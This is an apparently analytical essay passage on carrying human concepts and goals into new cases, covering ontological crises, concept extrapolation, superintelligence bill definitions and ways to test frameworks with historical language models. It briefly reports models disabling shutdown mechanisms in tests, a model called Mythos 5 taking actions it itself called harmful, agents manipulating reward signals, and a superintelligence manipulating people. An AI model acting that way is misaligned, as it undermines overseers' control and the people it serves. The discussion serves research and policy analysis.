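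Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that judges should look at a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear. His example was a working army truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but that may be no reason to keep it out. Fuller's advice works well when a new case leaves the purpose intact. The toy car is harder because two of the lawmakers' purposes conflict.

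### Carrying a goal into a new model

A judge can decide how to extend a rule to a new case, but a machine that pursues a fixed goal needs a procedure for this. De Blanc (2011) tries to provide one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He calls the agent's model of its surroundings an ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal is no longer clearly defined. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, leaving it unclear what the goal requires.

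Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, such as a reward signal, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. But they care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. De Blanc therefore wants to define the goal in terms of the world and translate it when the model changes.

He assumes that both models have a limited number of states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. The method has three steps:

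1. Choose a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. Choose a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way. It need not be an exact inverse.
2. Adjust both maps until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. Someone should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly.
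3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

For the second step, the computer looks for the maps that make this total as small as possible:

total = sum over actions x of [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first part compares the models' predictions about actions, and the last two terms compare their predictions about sensor readings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 1 and the translation gives it 0.9, D is about 0.1. If the translation gives it 0.5, D is about 0.7, and if it gives zero, D is infinite.

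De Blanc tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program started from random maps ten times, and the best result was this:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal had been old square 3 |
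|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, where the answer is less obvious. Old square 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits square 4 and the second fits square 3. The map favours square 4, but a programmer might have meant either one.

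Even the best maps are imperfect, because the old model's corridor of four squares can't fully reproduce the new model's corridor of five. In the new model, an agent on square 3 that steps right will reach square 4. Translating into the old model and back gives only a 36% chance of square 4 and a 50% chance of square 5.

A goal can survive the loss of its concepts if the new theory includes something that behaves as the old concepts described. Suppose a chemist in 1770 could have told a machine to keep the air in a room low in phlogiston. Air full of phlogiston was supposed to put out candles and suffocate mice, as air without oxygen does. A good mapping from the old theory to the new one would match phlogiston-filled air with air that lacks oxygen, so the machine would supply oxygen, and the chemist would probably be satisfied.

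But structure isn't always what people care about. If a machine's old model contained a single state, "the painting is on the wall", and its new model distinguished the original painting from a perfect copy, the two new states might behave alike and look alike to its sensors. The map would then give the copy the same value as the original. The method also treats every unclear case as a matter of probability. If a patient on a ventilator matched "alive" and "dead" equally well, the machine would act as though there were an even chance that the patient was alive. The doctors in 1954 faced a different problem, since they knew the patient's condition and had to decide what to call it.

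De Blanc says the method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors. A more basic objection is that there may be no utility function to translate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are mostly implicit and come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, so nobody can reduce them to one function. If so, the method could not translate all human values, though it could still translate a narrow goal, such as controlling a room's temperature.

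### Finding the ways a concept could be extended

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, approaches the problem through the examples a system has learned from. He says that a concept splinters when features that used to occur together no longer do. He uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept to the new cases in a way that people would accept.

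Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a simple test of this in 2022. A program learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It could be learning to recognise expressions or words, and the training pictures don't distinguish between the two. Then it gets a picture of a smiling face labelled "sad". An ordinary program will probably follow whichever feature was easier to learn. Armstrong wants the program to detect that its training fits two concepts, work out both, and then either ask a person which one they meant or act cautiously until that is clear.

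Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn have developed a similar method. They train a program to find several rules that agree on the labelled examples but disagree on new, unlabelled ones. A person then labels a few of the new examples to choose between the rules. The same problem arises with goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Aligned AI reported in 2023 that its own method did better at this game.

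These methods would have helped de Blanc's agent, which could have asked whether "square 3" meant the one near the right end. But they work best when engineers already have examples in which one feature is present without the other. Hospitals in 1940 had no patients with a beating heart and a dead brain, so nobody could have used such a patient to ask what "dead" should mean. Engineers can invent cases, as Waismann did with his cat, but only ones they can imagine.

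### Shared concepts before shared values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people should make sure AI systems share their concepts before trying to give them human values. They mention a well-known experiment in which an adult pours equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and a young child says the tall glass has more. The adult and child might find it hard to agree on a fair way to share juice even if both wanted equal shares, because they disagree about what is equal.

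Rane and colleagues also discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing there. American accident investigators found that it kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. The missing concept clearly led to her death. But as the second camp might point out, the car didn't need to identify her in order to stop, because a more general concept, "something moving into the car's path", would have been enough.

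A 2023 paper by Rane, Mark Ho, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths gives a more precise argument. AI systems can learn what people want by watching what they do, but this goes wrong if the system assumes that people see the situation as it does. Suppose a gap in a fence leads to a nearby café, but someone walks past the gap and goes to a distant café. An observer who assumes that the person noticed the gap will conclude that they prefer the distant café, when they may not have seen the gap. The paper shows mathematically that such errors can be systematic, and reports experiments in which human observers took account of how the other person understood the situation.

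This supports learning concepts and values together more than learning concepts first. A system can also share a human concept in two senses: it might understand the concept well enough to predict how people would use it, or it might use the concept to guide its own actions. Adults, for example, understand how the child judges the juice without judging it that way themselves. If a system could use only human concepts, people would lose much of what they might want from it, as the ants do in Conitzer's memoirs when humans may take only actions that ants recognise.

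### Cases that people have never judged

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks advanced AI systems will often have to extend human concepts without help. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, he compares people's existing judgements to training data. They show how a concept such as honesty applies to familiar cases, and philosophy partly consists of extending it to unfamiliar ones. Philosophers propose a principle, compare it with their intuitions about particular cases, and revise either or both until they fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium.

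Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct way to extend a concept. If someone asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, several ways of developing our present moral ideas may be equally consistent. People may still want an AI to develop those ideas their way, even if they couldn't explain what their way is. Hart's lawmakers are in a similar position when they see the toy car.

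According to Carlsmith, an AI extends human concepts well if it reaches conclusions that people would endorse on reflection. To do this, it must be both able and disposed to reason as people would. He expects very capable systems to have the ability, because they will know how people would extend their concepts, but he thinks the disposition will be harder to ensure. Mythos 5 had a similar gap between ability and disposition when it took actions that it described as harmful if asked about them.

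Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Most people would agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but they disagree about emotional rhetoric. A superintelligence might be able to predict how a person would respond to anything it said, far better than a parent can with a child. It would then constantly face choices that no human adviser or advertiser has faced. Carlsmith says it might be unable to ask people what to do, because the case is too complicated for them to understand, there isn't time, or the way it asks would determine the answer. If it can foresee that one wording will get a yes and another a no, choosing between them could itself be manipulative.

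Carlsmith argues that a concept has to withstand only the pressure that a particular system will put on it, so it doesn't have to be perfect. A system that checks whether its actions are honest puts less pressure on "honest" than one that tries to be as honest as possible. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once argued that people couldn't even build a machine that made paperclips as they understood them, because it would search for strange objects that only just counted. Unclear cases may also matter less. Someone who values life can reasonably care less about a self-copying pattern in a computer, whether or not it counts as alive. Some judgments, such as that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, don't require subtle philosophy.

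Carlsmith would therefore start with systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, and use them to help with the subtler questions. Manipulation doesn't fit this plan well, since these systems could already manipulate the people they are helping. He suggests training on good examples of people extending a concept in practice, having experts judge the results, and studying how systems change their views when they reflect.

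Expert judgement may not be enough. One commenter on the essay points out that human evaluations may become unreliable when a system far more capable than people is optimising for them. People also disagree so much about philosophy that many of them must be wrong, which makes it hard to choose whose examples to use. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful, partly because philosophy needs no experiments, so AI could do it quickly. Carlsmith treats the lack of experiments as a difficulty. A chemist with a wrong theory eventually gets a surprising result, but a system that had extended the concept of "manipulation" badly might never get one, particularly if it had persuaded people to agree with it.

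### Defining superintelligence in law

Lawmakers have begun to define superintelligence before anyone has built it. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026) says in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI systems that outperform people at thinking in most domains or tasks, and the second covers systems that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry out the plan. Companies would also have to stop work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new department has set rules.

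Small changes in such definitions can change what a law bans. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published three weeks earlier, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would have banned human-level AI as well. The later definition still leaves open which humans to compare a system with and how to count tasks. Because it requires a system to beat people in most domains, not virtually all, it is open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights. A system with uneven abilities could count as a superintelligence on one list of tasks but not on another.

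The most disputed part of the bill bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

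In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that existing systems already have some of these traits. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It is debatable whether they *greatly* accelerate research. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. But "automate" is not qualified by "greatly", and a system with even one of the traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy.

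The sponsors could accept that the ban covers today's strongest models, since they want to pause work on such models. The objection is more damaging to the word "precursor", because some of the traits meant to identify systems on the way to superintelligence also fit systems that are nowhere near it. In 2019, a poker program called Pluribus bluffed well enough to beat professional players, and its training used about $150 worth of computing. A court might decide that bluffing isn't deception, or that Congress didn't mean poker, but it would be doing what Hart's judge does with the toy car. The meaning of "could lead to" is clear enough, but the phrase is difficult to apply because nobody knows which traits will lead to superintelligence.

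A threshold based on computing power avoids most of these arguments. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them will reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days, so a company can tell before it starts training whether the rule applies. But the number of operations is only a proxy for what people are worried about. As engineers learn to train models more efficiently, a system below the threshold can become as capable as one that used to be above it. Lawmakers also disagree about where to set the threshold. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets it ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

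That bill uses other kinds of definition too. It defines superintelligence partly by superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, and defines an "adverse AI incident" largely by what happens, such as a loss of control or a threat to critical infrastructure. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises its focus on the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the institute where de Blanc wrote his paper.)

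| Definition by | Example | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | At least 10²⁵ training operations | A company can calculate it before training | A more efficient system stays below the line |
| Capability | Beats people in most domains | It applies however the system works | People disagree about which tasks to count, or a system hides what it can do |
| Effect | A threat to critical infrastructure | It concerns the harm itself | The harm may happen before anyone can apply the rule |

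The second definition in the Sanders bill combines capability and effect, since it covers systems *able* to destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody can safely test this by letting a system try. "Destruction" would probably remain clear however strange the system, but "disempowerment" might not. If people gradually and willingly let AI make most decisions, they would still have the right to take those decisions back but might no longer be able to. The usual signs of having power would then no longer occur together, as happened with the signs of death. Some of the incidents in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have a similar weakness. For example, identifying "scheming behavior" requires judging what a system is like as well as what it did.

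Lawmakers can combine the definitions, using computing power to decide which systems to test and capability to decide which to restrict. They can also plan for their terms to fail, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, which takes effect if Congress approves it. A president's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" doesn't change what either bill covers, because each defines its own terms.

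Leaving terms open for officials or judges to settle is harder to justify when a violation can bring 20 years in prison, as under the Sanders bill. William McBoyle was convicted over a stolen aeroplane under a US law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which an aeroplane arguably is, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1931 because people should have fair warning of what is a crime. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

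## How to test a framework against novelty in advance

Congress learned only after somebody stole an aeroplane that its law on stolen vehicles might not cover aeroplanes. To find the gaps in their concepts in advance, people planning for superintelligence can try hindcasts, unfamiliar cases, substitution, rival frameworks, warning signs and scenario exercises.

A framework can fail at prediction or at description, and a test of one may not reveal a failure of the other. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned to predict orbits, but *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that it produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, all of them wrong. The model was small, with 109 million parameters (the numbers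 that training adjusts) according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the largest language models. Conversely, everyone might agree that a new AI system is an agent and still have no idea what it will do.

Hindcasts, rival frameworks and warning signs mainly test a framework's predictions, while sorting unfamiliar cases tests its descriptions. Scenario exercises can test either. Substitution checks whether a prediction depends on a particular description.

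### Hindcasts

A hindcast applies a framework to a past case using only information available before the outcome. For example, someone could use what chemists had written by 1770 to work out what the phlogiston theory implied about the gas released by heating mercury calx. But anyone who does this today already knows about oxygen, and may pick out the facts that turned out to matter. Comparing older ideas about AI with the AI that was later built has the same weakness.

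Researchers have tried to avoid this by training language models only on text from before a cutoff date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, especially when it bears only indirectly on a question.

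By late 2026 there were several historical models, mostly in English, though *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for Classical Chinese. One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built another, TypewriterLM, and asked five models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An answer counted as correct here if it gave accurate information that wasn't in the question:

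| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is close to zero, as it should be. A value near zero doesn't rule out leaks, though, because a model that retains little of its training data will also retain little of any leaked text. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leaks, but it also failed on nearly all the events its training data should have covered.

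Later knowledge can get in at every stage:

- Library records may have the wrong date. Luo and colleagues found that their main source sometimes dated a journal by its first issue, which let in later volumes. TypewriterLM could therefore answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.
- Editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues tried to filter out documents with anachronisms, but talkie still had some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.
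- Modern AI software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many errors that, for the same amount of computing, a model learns only about 30% as well as it would from human transcriptions.
- Developers often use a modern model to teach a historical one to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had Claude grade talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie started to answer in the style of a web list. To avoid such influence, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made up of words from an old source passage and a short list of common words.

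A model's label doesn't guarantee its cutoff date either. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 includes some later data, so its developer also trained a stricter version. Experts can also misjudge whether a passage is anachronistic. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) asked two English scholars to tell real Victorian passages from ones their model had written. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s.

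So far, historical models have derived very little. After seeing some examples, talkie wrote a few correct programs in Python, a language from 1991, but each was a single line or a small change to an example. Given a function that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

A test in physics has gone worse. An independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described puzzling observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张 reports that the model once suggested light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Usually it just produced sentences that sounded like physics. Hla had also given it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which was an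 important step towards general relativity, so even a success would have been partly due to the hint.

Such a failure is hard to interpret because the concepts of 1900 may have been inadequate, or the model may have been too weak to use them. The wording of a test also affects the result. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can work out the consequences of new assumptions but have no mechanism for inventing them. If so, failing to find relativity would reveal a limitation of language models, not of the physics of 1911. But the historical models are tiny by current standards, and Mullainathan thinks an AI introduced some small new abstractions when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by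 Paul Erdős in May 2026.

Researchers could separate these explanations by first giving the model a problem that people solved after the cutoff with concepts that existed before it. If the model also fails at that problem, its failure to discover relativity doesn't show whether the need for new concepts was the obstacle.

Einstein already showed that a person could get from the concepts of 1911 to general relativity. A different hindcast would be more useful to planners: checking what an old framework still got right after scientists replaced it. Astronomers could keep the eclipse predictions they had made with Newton's theory after 1915, although they had to give up the idea that gravity is a force acting across space. If predictions about what things do usually outlast accounts of what things are, planners should rely more on the predictions. Checking this would require a sample of old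 frameworks chosen without regard to how well they did.

A hindcast can test description as well. Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted their model, whose training text stopped at 1875, with words for later inventions. For "computer", it wrote about an enlarged and "hypertrophied" lung. They suggest a path from computing to statistics, then to statistics of illness and death, then to diseased lungs. They treat the answer as a Victorian attempt to make sense of something unknown. But a version of this model did badly on Victorian history, so the answer may just be rambling. The word also existed in 1875, when it meant a person who did calculations. A fairer test would describe a modern computer in Victorian words and see whether a better model could say anything sensible about it.

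### Unfamiliar cases

A researcher could test whether "tool" and "agent" still work as descriptions by asking several people to independently sort a list of strange systems, real or invented, into those categories. The list might include a company with no human staff, or a program that splits into a thousand copies and merges again. If the categories fit, people should mostly agree.

Some agreement will happen by luck, so the researcher needs to allow for it. Suppose two raters sort 20 systems, and each calls ten of them tools and ten agents:

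| | Second rater: tool | Second rater: agent |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: tool | 7 | 3 |
| First rater: agent | 3 | 7 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 0.7. If they had used the labels at random but just as often, both would have said "tool" a quarter of the time and "agent" a quarter of the time, so they would have agreed on half the systems. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

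kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.4 means that the labels have some shared meaning, but not enough for a law that treats tools and agents differently. The estimate is also very uncertain because it covers only 20 systems. Its 95% range is about 0 to 0.8, and narrowing that to about 0.3 to 0.5 would take about 300 systems.

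The meaning of an agreement count also depends on the mix of cases. If both raters call 18 of the 20 systems tools but pick different ones as the two agents, they agree on 16. That is more than 14, but chance alone would give 16.4 on average, so kappa is slightly negative.

A low kappa may only mean that the raters were careless or badly briefed. The researcher can check by having the same people sort familiar things, such as hammers and estate agents. If kappa is 0.9 for those and 0.4 for the strange systems, the disagreement comes from the cases. Letting raters answer "neither" or "both" also helps. Many "neither" answers would suggest a conceptual gap, and many "both" answers may point to a conceptual conflict, which needs a different repair.

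High agreement doesn't prove that a description is right. Young children would mostly agree that the tall glass holds more juice, even when the amounts are equal. Low agreement doesn't prove that a description is wrong, either. The two English scholars had a kappa of 0.271, which works out to agreement on 13 of 20 passages, but one of them identified all ten of the machine's passages and the other only six. Grigorian and Yaghoobian could look up who was right, but nobody has an answer key for whether an AI is a "tool" or an "agent".

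### Substitution

The next test is to ban a key word, restate the claim without it, and see whether the same predictions follow. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends a similar test for finding out whether two people disagree about the world or only about a word.

Take the claim that an AI agent will resist being switched off. Without the word "agent", it could become either of these:

1. A language model that a program repeatedly asks for its next action will resist being switched off.
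2. A system that always chooses whatever best serves one fixed measure of value will resist being switched off.

Omohundro's argument about self-preservation supports the second version, but most AI agents in use in 2026 fit only the first. Someone who says "agent" throughout could prove the claim about one kind of system and then apply it to the other without noticing. The first version might still be true, but it needs evidence such as the tests in which some models have disabled shutdown mechanisms.

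If people can still derive a prediction without the banned word, it doesn't depend on that word, and they can keep it even if they later give up the concept. If they can't, either the word was hiding a mistake or the restatement left out something important. Such omissions are common. For example, someone who bans "money" and describes coins and notes instead will lose most of economics. It is also easy to keep the banned concept by accident, for instance by replacing "wants" with "has the goal of". Hewitt and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing descriptions of their new words in prompts.

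*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses substitution to test language models. It restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and checks whether a model can solve them. This stops a model from recognising a discovery by its name, but the model may still recognise the problem, because its training data contains the answer. Giving the puzzles to a historical model, trained only on text from before the discoveries, would be a better test of discovery.

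### Rival frameworks

A prediction gives a framework little support if rival frameworks predict the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alan Musgrave's proposal that a prediction counts as novel if the best rival theory doesn't also make it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory predicted it, but the prediction was novel by this standard because Newton's theory didn't make it.

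It helps to write down a framework's predictions in advance. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagines two people who both forecast that a coin's 100th toss will be heads. One makes the forecast after watching the first 99 tosses. The other predicts all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The second person's forecast for the last toss is far more believable, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, and a reliable method is a better explanation than luck. Someone who can explain every surprise in AI after it happens is in the first person's position.

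Realists and pluralists about intelligence could test their views by predicting how training a model further on mathematics alone will affect ten unrelated abilities. Realists might give an 80% chance that at least seven will improve, and pluralists 20%. If at least seven do, the result is four times as likely on the realists' view, so an undecided observer should move from even odds to four to one in favor of realism. Both sides have to agree in advance which abilities are unrelated, or pluralists could say afterwards that the tests all relied on mathematics.

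Testing a framework by its predictions is usually difficult because a broad framework rarely predicts anything until someone adds further assumptions, and its supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment that supporters of two theories of consciousness had helped to design. The researchers recorded what each theory predicted about brain activity before observing 256 people looking at images. The results went against some predictions of both theories, and both kept their defenders. The experiment was still useful because it showed which parts of the theories needed repair. If the researchers had only compared the theories with each other, they might have declared a winner when neither had done well.

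### Warning signs written in advance

Scientists have to live with some anomalies, as Kuhn observed, but people who wait until an anomaly appears to decide whether it matters can defend any framework. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion through the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect.

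Karl Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if it only explains away a difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Suspicion of such hypotheses is reasonable but can be too strict. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried off some energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a rescue that critics could call ad hoc, and Pauli himself worried that nobody would ever detect the particle. Physicists detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, would judge a whole series of such repairs by whether they lead to new discoveries or only explain past failures.

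A group that relies on a framework can therefore write down in advance which results would count against it, how many failures the group will tolerate, and how soon any repair must lead to a successful new prediction. The group can choose the limit by calculating how often frameworks of different accuracy would reach it. Suppose the framework's supporters say that its predictions come true 90% of the time, and they agree to reconsider after five failures in 20 predictions. If they are right about the 90%, they will reach five failures only about 4% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, they will reach the limit about 76% of the time. Lowering the limit to four would raise the chance of detecting the less accurate framework to 89%, but would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 13%. These figures assume that the predictions are independent, and 20 predictions about one model may not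 be.

Different signs show that a description is failing. A company that records AI incidents could track the share that its engineers file under "other", or the number of exceptions it has had to add to its definitions. It could also look for cases where features that normally occur together appear separately, as happened with the signs of death. Someone with no stake in the framework should do the counting.

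A list of warning signs can include only the signs someone thinks of. Chemists in 1890 might have listed a new element with an atomic weight that didn't fit as a sign of trouble for the periodic table, but probably not an element that formed no compounds. A catch-all sign, such as any result that three outside experts can't classify, covers some of what the list leaves out.

### Scenario exercises

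In a scenario exercise, people imagine several futures in detail and work out what they would do in each. The best-known success was at the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's team considered a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973. But people tell that story because it went well, so it isn't evidence of how often such exercises help.

Experiments with scenarios have given mixed results. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then thought the outcome they had imagined was more likely, although they had learned nothing new. Philip Tetlock found that when experts considered many detailed scenarios, the probabilities they assigned could add up to more than 100%, and that open-minded experts were especially prone to this. In a forecasting tournament, Barbara Mellers and colleagues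 found that a short training in probability improved forecasts more than one in scenarios.

There is better evidence that scenarios change how people plan. Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that scenarios didn't reliably make transport planners less confident, but did make them favour more flexible investments. Flexibility is worth having if the list of possibilities is incomplete, even if forecasts don't improve.

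An exercise can also reinforce the framework it is meant to test. In 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic. The exercise revealed weaknesses, such as a shortage of places in social care. But officials had planned to cope with a flu outbreak they couldn't stop, and had given little thought to stopping a different virus from spreading. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had known about other coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, so they could have described the kind of pandemic they left out.

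To test a framework with a scenario, the organisers should have outsiders write the scenario and keep it from the participants until the test begins. The participants then try to apply their definitions and rules, while someone notes each point where they can't. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI merge after one has caused damage. A court might ask which system was responsible, and the participants might find that their rules work only if that system still exists separately. Even an unlikely scenario can reveal this kind of problem.

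### Cases that nobody can describe

All these tests use cases that somebody could describe, and so would any cleverer test, because whoever writes a test has to specify what is in it. Passing therefore can't show that a framework would cope with something indescribable. Conitzer's ants could have passed any number of tests about bridges, food and anteaters without getting any closer to the idea of an infection.

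Hindcasts partly avoid this problem. The person running the test has a concept that the old framework lacked, so they can see how people coped with something they couldn't yet describe. But hindcasts can only use concepts that people eventually learned, which leaves out any they could never learn, the kind that worries the first camp most.

Failures are still informative. If people can't agree whether today's coding agents are tools, there is little reason to expect them to agree about much stranger machines. A long run of passes is also good evidence about how a framework will handle the next case from the same source, which is the next case most regulators and engineers will have to deal with. If a framework handles 60 independent cases without a failure, its failure rate on cases of that kind is probably below 5%, because a framework with a 5% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance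 of passing all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

It may also be possible to test whether people would notice that they need a new concept, which is easier than foreseeing the concept itself. Rayleigh had no idea that argon existed, but he could tell from weighing nitrogen that something was wrong. Historical models allow a rough version of this test. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events were to talkie. (A description to which the model gives a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits of surprise, and they divided this number by the length of the description.) Surprise rose for events after talkie's 1930 cutoff, particularly those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for their own model and none for a modern one.

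A model can thus signal that something is unfamiliar without having the concepts to describe it. The signal is crude, because descriptions of recent events contain new names and words whether or not they involve a new idea. Researchers could improve it by describing old and new inventions in equally old-fashioned language and comparing the scores. Even then, it would respond only to things that looked strange, and a superintelligence could do something people have no concept of while everything they could observe looked normal.
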